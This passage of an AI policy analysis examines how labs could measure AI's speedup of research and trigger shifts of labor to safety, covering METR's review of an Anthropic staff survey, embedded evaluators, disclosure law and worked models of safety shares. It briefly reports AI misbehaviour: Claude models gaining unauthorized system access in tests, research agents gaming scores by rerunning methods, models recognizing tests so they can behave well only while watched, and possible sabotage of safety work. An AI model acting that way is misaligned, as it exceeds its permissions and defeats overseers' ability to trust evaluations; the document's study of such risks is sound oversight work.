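Sarma and colleagues present both sides of this argument for AI policy in general. Being unprepared for powerful AI could be disastrous, and much early preparation, such as better ways to test models, is useful whenever powerful AI arrives. But they warn that people easily underestimate the downsides of acting early because these are spread out and hard to see, and that someone could use the possibility of disaster to justify almost any precaution. This seems right, and it is a reason to consider how much harm a given false alarm would do. A lab can accept quite a few false alarms if each one leads to a small, reversible shift of labor, but not if each one halves capabilities research.

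A trigger that responds to either of two signs makes late action less likely and false alarms more likely. Suppose a lab tracks two signs, the pace of progress and the results of a test of autonomous research. Each misses a dangerous speedup 30% of the time and gives a false alarm in 10% of years, and their errors are independent. If the lab acts on either sign, it misses 9% of dangerous speedups and has a false alarm in 19% of years. If it requires both, it misses 51% and has a false alarm in 1% of years.

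By October 2026, the pace of research at Anthropic had roughly doubled, but AI couldn't yet do the most important research alone. A lab using a hard test would therefore have acted under the first rule but not the second. Davidson's proposal works like the first rule, which seems the better choice as long as the lab can reverse its response, as it could with a pause or a first shift of labor.

Sarma and colleagues doubt that any indicator should automatically trigger a response. AI has passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, and policy didn't change much in response. They say that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. But they don't describe anyone promising to act when AI passed those exams, so the limited policy change is only weak evidence about thresholds that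 come with a commitment.

They do support explicit triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They also think yearly assessments would be too slow if powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s. In the worked example, the speedup quadruples between yearly assessments but grows by about a quarter between Davidson's two-month checks.

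## Who measures the speedup, and what outsiders can check

Almost every measurement that a trigger could use depends on staff, code, accounts and unreleased models that only the developer has. The developer also has a stake in the result. A high speedup helps it raise money and hire people, but once a rule requires it to move chips away from capabilities research when the speedup passes 3x, it also has a reason to want a low one.

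Even a company acting in good faith has to choose among measures that can differ by a factor of two or more, and nobody can yet prove which is right. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic published a staff estimate of 4x for Mythos Preview along with its judgment that AI hadn't doubled the pace of progress. The two are consistent under Greenblatt's formula, but only the second affects Anthropic's commitments. Honest people could reach a convenient figure through how they word a question, whom they ask, or which answers they challenge.

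### METR's review of the February report

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. The argument relied mainly on the company's survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) published an outside review of the argument in May.

METR saw more than the public did. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs of acceleration, and examples of mistakes Opus 4.6 had made. METR got only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with five respondents.

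METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies several problems with the survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have given the same result as sixteen who thought it impossible. The survey's title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this could lead people to understate what the model could do. It was similarly worried that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard.

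The small sample limits what the survey can rule out, though METR treated its size as a minor issue. If 17% of all staff thought the model had crossed the line, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

Anthropic had also miscounted. It reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five it contacted had never directly answered the question. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50%, and one answer was missing.

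The METR objection that matters most for a trigger is that Anthropic tried to show only that AI couldn't fully automate research. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction. A company that checks only for full replacement would miss that speedup.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. A model used only inside a company has no such public record. In August, Anthropic described an internal system called Model 2, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)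 quotes Anthropic as saying it has no current plans to release the model, so outsiders can test it only if Anthropic lets them.

METR asked Anthropic to let respondents give any percentage, or at least to offer an option below 1%. It also wanted neutral wording, more respondents, and an account of how long they had used the model. It suggested tracking measures that might change earlier, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on each input to research.

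The review took two months, and Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview before the review came out. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication. It didn't veto or redact anything, but METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

### What Anthropic changed afterwards

METR updated its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the miscount and one smaller detail in the public report. Anthropic's later work also addresses some of the larger objections. Its poll on Mythos Preview had about 130 respondents, and its August Risk Report considers how much AI speeds up progress as well as whether AI could replace researchers.

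The August report also introduced CoBench, a test in which models try to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the blog thezvi, that Model 2 solved 62.8% of them, and that Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would solve about 85%. Mythos 5 solved 50.3% and the older Mythos Preview solved 54.8%, even though Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably. This suggests that the score is noisy or doesn't track general ability very closely. Outsiders can't easily find out which, because the problems come from Anthropic's own work.

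Anthropic was less confident in its August assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted by Axios. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company to its mission, could have asked for an outside review of the report but hadn't. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway.

### Greenblatt's requests

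Greenblatt made his requests in April, after Anthropic had reported the 4x figure with almost no detail about the poll. He had reason to want more detail, because if he came to believe in a true 4x labor speedup, he would shorten his median estimate of the time until AI automates coding from four years to about 1.3 years. He expects that some people at Anthropic would move their forecasts later if the speedup turned out lower than they think.

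In the post for Redwood Research, he asked Anthropic to publish the poll's exact question and how long people had spent answering it, and to say so if the company didn't find the poll very meaningful. He also wanted the company and key individuals such as co-founder Jared Kaplan to give their own estimates of a precisely defined quantity. Ideally, he thought, an outside organization would survey staff, managers and leaders at all the AI companies in the same way.

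Anthropic has since met some of these requests with its extended survey on Mythos and the speedup estimates in its later system cards. But those estimates are for the progress speedup, so readers still have to guess what the company believes the labor speedup is. METR's autumn assessment, which drew on conversations with staff, comes closest to the outside survey, though it covers one company. Greenblatt also asked for the modeling behind Anthropic's 40x claim, which the company doesn't appear to have published.

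METR asks for surveys with more respondents, while Greenblatt would rather survey employees who understand the different kinds of speedup and are interested in forecasting AI than survey an unbiased sample. These employees would give fewer confused answers, but people who enjoy forecasting AI may share opinions about how fast it is moving. A company could ask these employees and a broader sample the same question and publish both averages.

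A commenter on the Redwood Research post suggested that outsiders write the survey they want labs to run, since the labs may not know what to ask. METR's value questions, which 349 people have answered, would be a reasonable start.

### Who should collect what

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics, partly because existing data, mostly benchmark scores, can't show how often AI's mistakes get past human reviewers. They recommend that each actor focus on metrics that have received relatively little attention. The table lists their suggestions for companies.

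| What the company would learn | Easier to collect | Harder to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI speeds up safety work as much as capabilities work | Tests of AI on research tasks, staff surveys | Randomized comparisons of people and AI |
| Whether people can still oversee research | Use of AI in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, what AI may do without approval | Cases of AI subverting the work, studies of errors that reviewers missed |
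| How far automation has gone | Number of researchers, division of computing power, capital's share of research spending | How researchers spend their time |

Outside researchers can estimate the number of researchers and the division of computing power from public sources. They can also build time-tracking software and design surveys for companies to use. Chan and colleagues want governments to set up confidential reporting on AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion by AI, the division of computing power, and capital's share of spending.

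Governments could collect these figures as industry-wide totals or averages, which would protect each company's secrets. Those figures would help a government follow the industry, but they wouldn't work for a trigger. Suppose four companies have labor speedups of 1.2x, 1.2x, 1.3x and 3.5x. The average is 1.8x, so a government that saw only the average wouldn't know that one company had passed 3x.

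### Metrics without limits

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish some figures of this kind. Besides its automation index, Anthropic reports how well people can oversee its agents and what resources its research uses. OpenAI reports how fast its experiments run, how its researchers use coding agents, and how often people have to intervene. But Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that neither company has proposed a value at which these metrics would trigger limits. Anthropic's 2x threshold applies to the pace of progress, so the share of research that Claude leads could rise from 26% to 90% without obliging the company to do anything.

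Choosing a value is hard, and one AI researcher they quote doubts it would help, because the more concrete a red line is, the further it is from the risk people worry about. Companies can also change a limit. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the lab would rewrite the threshold or find another way to ignore the event.

Bodkin and colleagues propose an audit that doesn't require measuring automation. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as in a thesis defense. Together, they must have a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behavior and the process, and a good understanding of the findings. They don't have to explain the model's inner workings better than the rest of the field can.

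Staff who fail an audit must stop developing that piece of work and hold back any release that depends on it until they fix the problem. A unit with repeated failures loses its permission to release models. Auditors would examine only a sample, which limits the cost. If the staff don't understand a tenth of a lab's contributions, 20 random audits would have an 88% chance of catching at least one of those contributions.

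These audits would detect agents working faster than people can follow, which is one of the dangers a trigger is meant to address, but they wouldn't measure the speedup. A lab at 1.2x with careless staff could fail, and a lab at 4x could pass if its staff took the time to understand what the agents had done. A failed audit is therefore a good reason to slow down, but weak evidence about whether AI labor has become useful enough to move to safety.

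### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this isn't enough, partly because many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model. The argument is even stronger for speedup, which outsiders can't measure by testing the model alone because it depends on how staff and agents work together.

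In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month, leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on working with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic has begun embedding outside evaluators, starting with the consultancy Accenture. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it. Accenture fits this standard poorly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic,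 and Anthropic will also pay for the evaluation. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that they shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16 for what it calls a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presents the arrangement as fulfilling the White House accord, which calls for less.

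Access has already changed what outsiders know about speedup, since METR's November estimate drew on Anthropic's internal data. But readers can't check the evidence Anthropic redacted. An evaluator can reduce this problem by stating how much the redactions matter. METR did so in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk of AI agents operating without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

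Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or refute. Apollo is concerned with scheming, but "AI has not doubled our rate of progress" would work as such a claim. Apollo also warns that evaluations may achieve little if the findings barely influence the company's decisions. None of the pledges commits a company to move labor to safety when an evaluator reports a high speedup.

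### What the law requires

The accord is voluntary, and the companies have considerable control over what evaluators see and publish. Bodkin and colleagues note that laws that apply when a company releases a model don't cover automated research, because companies use their newest models internally first. Such a law would never apply to Model 2 if Anthropic kept it internal.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A summary could mention speedup, but the law doesn't require developers to measure it.

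Securities law may lead companies to disclose more. A company that misleads investors in an S-1 can face lawsuits, so Anthropic had a legal reason to be careful when it wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. But investors mainly need to know about risks to the company, and a warning is much less useful for a trigger than a measurement.

### Which figures an outsider could verify

The measures differ in how much access to the company an outsider needs to check them and how much a published result would reveal to competitors.

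| Measure | What the outsider needs | What publication would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of released models | Nothing from the company | Nothing new |
| Pace including internal models | Access to those models or their scores | How far the company is ahead of its public models |
| Staff survey | Permission to question staff | Little, if only averages are public |
| Randomized trial | Control of the random assignment, records of the tasks | Little, if only the result is public |
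| Merged code per person | Access to the code repository | Little, as a ratio |
| Division of computing power | Usage records | Little as shares, a lot as totals |
| Whether AI caused an advance | Research records and interviews | Possibly the method itself |

A ratio reveals much less than the totals behind it. Anthropic lists its computing power as commercially sensitive, yet it has published the share of its research computing power that goes to safety. A labor speedup is also a ratio, so commercial sensitivity is a weak reason to keep it private.

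A company has a stronger case for secrecy when it has to show whether AI caused its progress, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. A trigger based on progress caused by AI would therefore depend on the judgment of the company and the few people it gives access. With a trigger based on labor speedup, an evaluator could write the survey question, choose the respondents, run a small trial to check their answers, and publish all the results without describing any research method.

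The evaluator would still depend on employees feeling free to answer. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees who worry about their jobs will give cautious answers, and a larger sample won't correct for that. An evaluator could help by collecting answers anonymously and keeping them from the company. Anthropic's own 2025 survey didn't do this, and it asked for respondents' names.

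## How much labor to move, and whether safety research speeds up too

A lab that trusts its speedup figure still has to decide what to move to safety when the figure passes the level the lab set. It can reassign AI agents, people, and the chips that run experiments.

Agents are the quickest to move, since the same chips can run them on either kind of research. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents are split between safety and other work in the same proportions as its computing power, about 12% of them do safety research, and raising that to 25% would mean reassigning about 3,900 agents. Experiment chips can take longer to move, because a lab may want to let a large training run finish first. But agents accomplish much less without them. By Greenblatt's formula, raising safety's share of labor from 10% to 15% would increase safety output by 50% if the chips moved too, and by only about 25% if they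 didn't.

People are probably the slowest, because they have to learn the new work.

### Anthropic's transfer of 150 engineers

The closest real case began in early April 2026, when Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defenses. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left pretraining and reinforcement learning, two stages of model training, to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

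Anthropic described the transfer on August 31, a month after disclosing that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. The transfer came months before those incidents, so it wasn't a response to them. Anthropic's stated reason was that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Mythos was capable enough for well-resourced attackers to want it, and the company was running more autonomous agents than its access controls could handle. Anthropic doesn't mention a speedup measurement. But heavy use of agents also drives the speedup, and the staff poll that gave 4x came out the same month as the transfer, so a 3x trigger based on that poll would have gone off at about the same time.

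The transfer shows that a leading lab can move many people during a close race and keep them in their new roles for two or three months. It is weaker evidence about moving people to alignment research, because a product engineer can probably learn to secure servers sooner than to study deception in models. METR found that Anthropic's models kept improving at about twice the old pace, but this is little evidence about how much a transfer would slow capabilities, because the 150 engineers had been building products.

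Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not promise a transfer like this in their published thresholds, though a company could have made such a promise internally. Anthropic says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that many of its safety goals will need large company-wide efforts, so it may make more transfers whether or not it adopts a trigger.

### Why safety research may speed up less

Greenblatt put numbers on his expectation that AI will help safety research less than capabilities research. One of his estimates for the AI 2040 roadmap assumes

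safety speedup = (capabilities speedup)^0.6

When AI speeds up capabilities labor 3x, it speeds up safety labor about 1.9x. At a 15x capabilities speedup, which he associates with an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, the safety speedup is about 5.1x. He expects the safety speedup to average about 3x between those two points and to fall somewhat further behind afterwards, with large uncertainty. The exponent relating the two speedups is a guess.

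One forecaster similarly expects most areas of capabilities research to go 10x faster than today before most areas of safety research do. They rated five areas of each from 1 to 10 on seven factors that make an area easier to speed up, then took weighted averages. Capabilities averaged 6.45 and safety 5.21. The software around agents scored highest, at 7.35, and alignment theory lowest, at 4.04. Improving pretraining algorithms was the exception among the capabilities areas, scoring below interpretability (the study of models' inner workings) and two other safety areas, at 5.37, because it needs so much computing power.

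The largest advantage capabilities research has over safety research is clearer feedback. A researcher who makes training cheaper can see the saving, while one who tries to make a model more honest may not know if it worked. Capabilities areas averaged 7.5 for feedback, and safety areas averaged 3.4. Capabilities research also involves more routine engineering, has more published material for AI to learn from, and has more commercial value to companies. A misaligned AI would also have more reason to sabotage safety research.

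Safety research's one big advantage is that it depends less on computing power. It averaged 8.1 on that factor, against 4.5 for capabilities, and the forecaster gave the factor the same weight as feedback. Doubling that weight would bring the overall averages to 5.9 for safety and 6.0 for capabilities, so the forecast depends heavily on how much a shortage of chips holds research back, which nobody has measured well. The forecaster spent about a week on the question, averaged their own ratings with those of three chatbots, and asks readers to take the conclusions lightly.

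Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, adds that the scores safety researchers do have may be misleading. A model can't fake solving a hard math problem, but one that recognizes a test of its honesty can behave well until the test is over. He cites Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, in which probes of the model's internal state found signs in 29% of transcripts that it recognized a test, while this appeared in its written output in about 1%. Some questions have no score, such as what it means for an AI to be aligned, or what it should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

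### What automated alignment researchers have done

Progress on some safety problems can be scored, and AI has done well on those. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether models can help alignment researchers as much as they now help develop their successors. Its agents worked on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and Anthropic reports that they outperformed human researchers.

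A more detailed test followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train a small open-weight model (one whose weights are public) for about 30 minutes on one chip, and get a score back. Agents could see each other's results and build on each other's code.

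The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark would have closed half the gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero.

The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods mostly still worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

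Twenty-eight people with at least a year of experience in technical safety research had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20%. But Claude's best method was only about 20% better than the best human proposal. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

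Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison between people and agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure, which would take about 75 hours of chip time for training alone. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. The study therefore doesn't measure how much AI speeds up safety research. A trial could measure that by giving safety researchers the same problems and chips, with and without agents.

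Agents still cost much less than researchers. An agent costs about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150. Excluding chips, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, and one researcher working for eight hours cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general abilities, but their tests could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. It would be hard to persuade a product team to adopt a safety method that makes a model noticeably worse at following instructions.

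The agents also cheated sometimes. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had rerun the same method hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported as the best involved cheating. They note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about how a scheming AI would behave.

The experiment closest to the work AI would do after a trigger used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to fix an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Its best method closed 65% of the gap on simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether such gains survive further reinforcement learning, which a lab might well do next.

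In all of this work, people chose the failures and checked the benchmarks before the agents began. Chen and colleagues warn that more serious failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which would make each attempt much slower to score. They think alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities.

A single speedup figure for safety research may therefore be misleading. Suppose some safety work speeds up as much as capabilities work and the rest doesn't speed up at all. To get Greenblatt's 5.1x when capabilities work goes 15x faster, about 86% of safety work, measured by the time it takes without AI, would have to speed up. That seems optimistic if much of the work is deciding what to measure, although labs could also shift their effort toward problems that already have a score.

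### How large the safety share would have to be

Assume, for illustration, that the output of each kind of research equals its share of labor times its speedup, and that experiment chips move along with the labor. A lab starts with 10% of its labor on safety, and safety speeds up by Greenblatt's 0.6 rule. To keep the old ratio of safety to capabilities output, the new share *s* must satisfy

s / (1 − s) = (0.1 / 0.9) × (capabilities speedup / safety speedup)

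At a capabilities speedup of 3x, the last term is 3 / 1.93, or 1.55, which gives a share of about 15%. The table also shows the share that would keep capabilities research at its old pace and put all the gains from AI into safety.

| Capabilities speedup | Safety speedup | Safety share that keeps the old ratio | Safety share that keeps the old pace of capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1x | 10% | 10% |
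| 3x | 1.9x | 15% | 70% |
| 5x | 2.6x | 17% | 82% |
| 15x | 5.1x | 25% | 94% |

Anthropic's 12% safety share would have to rise to about 17% at 3x and 29% at 15x to keep its ratio. The exponent, which sets how much safety research speeds up too, matters much more at 15x than at 3x. If it were 0.3, a lab that started at 10% would need 19% at 3x and 43% at 15x. If AI didn't help safety research at all, the same lab would need 25% at 3x and 63% at 15x.

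Accounting for scarce computing power makes the required shift smaller. By Greenblatt's formula, a 3x labor speedup makes capabilities research only about 1.8x faster. Greenblatt and Larsen think safety research gains more from extra labor than capabilities research does. If safety research's exponent on labor were 0.7 instead of 0.55, the safety share would have to rise to only about 11% at a 3x labor speedup and 14% at 15x.

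Davidson's two-to-one rule, which gives alignment at least 67%, goes far beyond any of this. In the simple model, a lab that followed it at a 3x speedup, Davidson's danger level, would do about 13 times as much safety research as before AI, while its capabilities research would go only 1.1x as fast. At a 15x speedup, capabilities research could go 5.6x as fast as before AI. The rule covers only the computing power that runs agents, so capabilities research would slow down less if the experiment chips stayed where they were.

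The right share depends on whether 10% was enough before. If it was, a modest increase would keep up at a 3x speedup. But companies chose that ratio under commercial pressure, so there is little reason to think it was adequate, and more capable models probably need more safety research per unit of progress. At 3x, these concerns are the main case for a large shift. At 15x, the gap between the speedups in capabilities and safety research could justify a large shift by itself if AI helps safety research much less than Greenblatt expects.

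### Reviewers, relabeling and rivals

More agents don't help much if people can't check what they produce. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic considers its code review bottleneck an example of Amdahl's law, under which the slowest step limits how much the whole process can speed up. Suppose review takes 20% of the time on a safety project and AI makes everything else 15x faster, so the project goes 3.9x faster. Doubling the agents would raise this only to 4.4x if it made everything else 30x faster, while doubling the reviewers would raise it to 6.5x if it halved review time. A lab that moves agents to safety should therefore move experienced people with them.

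Lermen estimates that ten thousand agents, each producing 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time would get through about a hundred million words, roughly 10,000 times less. People don't need to read everything. In Chen and colleagues' study, each agent wrote a short paper on its method before training, a monitor compared the paper with the code, and benchmarks measured the result. But Lermen points out that this kind of checking needs a trustworthy AI overseer, which is one of the things alignment research is supposed to produce.

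Anthropic had a version of this problem in the spring, when it was making new reinforcement learning environments faster than its systems could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and in that time flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

A lab could meet its target by relabeling work instead of moving labor, because a lot of work serves both safety and capabilities. For example, making a model less likely to cheat on its tasks is alignment research, but it also makes the model a better coding product. If 12% of a lab's labor is clearly safety work and another 15% could count as either, the lab could report 27% by reclassifying, more than the 25% in the table for a 15x speedup. A trigger should include a strict classification rule set in advance, such as Anthropic's practice of counting dual-purpose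 work as capabilities work, and an outside evaluator could check a sample of projects.

Rivals who don't shift labor to safety are a more serious problem. In the simple model, raising the safety share from 10% to 15% slows capabilities research by about 6%, so a lab loses about three weeks of progress a year. At 25%, it loses about two months a year. Under the two-to-one rule, a lab with a three-month lead would lose it in about five months if its rival kept up the lab's old pace. Competition is therefore a weak objection to a modest shift but a strong one to Davidson's, which is presumably why he allows an exception for labs that risk falling behind.

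A lab could make part of its shift conditional on what its rivals do, but the rivals would have to publish their safety shares in a form that others could verify. Greenblatt and Larsen also want some AI labor to go toward buying time, for example by developing technology to verify international agreements. The forecaster who compared areas of research suggests a smaller step, in which a lab gives each new model to its safety researchers for a month before using it for capabilities. Even that month's delay may be too much for a lab with a lead of a month or two.

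### The shift can cancel its own trigger

A trigger based on the pace of progress can switch itself off. Suppose a lab with 10% of its labor on safety promises to raise that share to 25% whenever AI makes its research progress at least 2x as fast. When progress reaches 2.2x, the lab moves the labor. Capabilities research now has 75% of the labor and chips instead of 90%, so progress falls to about 1.8x. The condition no longer holds, so the lab moves the labor back and progress returns to 2.2x. This cycle could repeat while the lab's AI stays just as capable.

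Under the two-to-one rule, measured progress would fall from 2.2x to about 0.8x, which is slower than before AI. Anyone who looked only at the pace would conclude that AI was no longer speeding up the lab.

A labor speedup avoids most of this, because it measures how much AI helps each person. But a company-wide average can still fall as staff move to safety. If AI makes capabilities staff 3.2x faster and safety staff 2x faster, the average is about 3.1x with 10% of labor on safety and 2.4x with two-thirds on safety. A trigger at 3x would go off and then reset. The lab can prevent this by measuring the speedup only on capabilities work, or by keeping each group's weight in the average fixed.

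Whether the fall in measured progress matters depends on the purpose of the rule. If the aim is to give regulators and safety teams time to adapt, slower progress is the intended result, and it might be reasonable to relax the rule a little. If the aim is to use AI labor for safety while it is valuable, the fall doesn't matter, because the labor is as valuable after the shift as before. The lab could also return to full speed within days by moving its agents back, so the danger of a sudden acceleration remains.

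One remedy is a shift that doesn't reverse automatically. Anthropic's April transfer worked this way, since teams went back when they met their exit criteria. A lab could, for example, require its monitoring to catch a set fraction of planted sabotage before any labor returned to capabilities. This would make a false alarm more disruptive, so the lab should also be able to end the shift if a second measurement shows the first was wrong.

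Another option is to set a lower level for moving labor back than for moving it over. In the 25% example, the reversal level would have to be below 1.8x, so 1.5x would work. A lower reversal level doesn't work for a shift as large as Davidson's, because measured progress would fall below any sensible level.

The lab could instead measure its potential speedup, meaning how much faster progress would be if it put everything into capabilities. In the Forethought note, Davidson asks labs to predict this. A simple estimate divides measured progress by the fraction of the original capabilities labor and chips that remains. If capabilities work drops from 90% to 75% of the lab's labor and chips, measured progress of 1.8x corresponds to a potential of about 2.2x, and the trigger stays on. After a two-to-one shift, the correction is much larger and so are the errors, because the estimate is only accurate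 if progress rises in proportion to labor and chips together.

Testing each new model on a fixed set of capabilities tasks would measure its potential speedup regardless of how the lab divides its labor. The lab could time a few researchers on those tasks with and without the model, even while most of its agents worked on safety. An outsider would have to help choose the tasks and watch the test, because a lab that wanted to move labor back to capabilities would have an incentive to find a low potential speedup.
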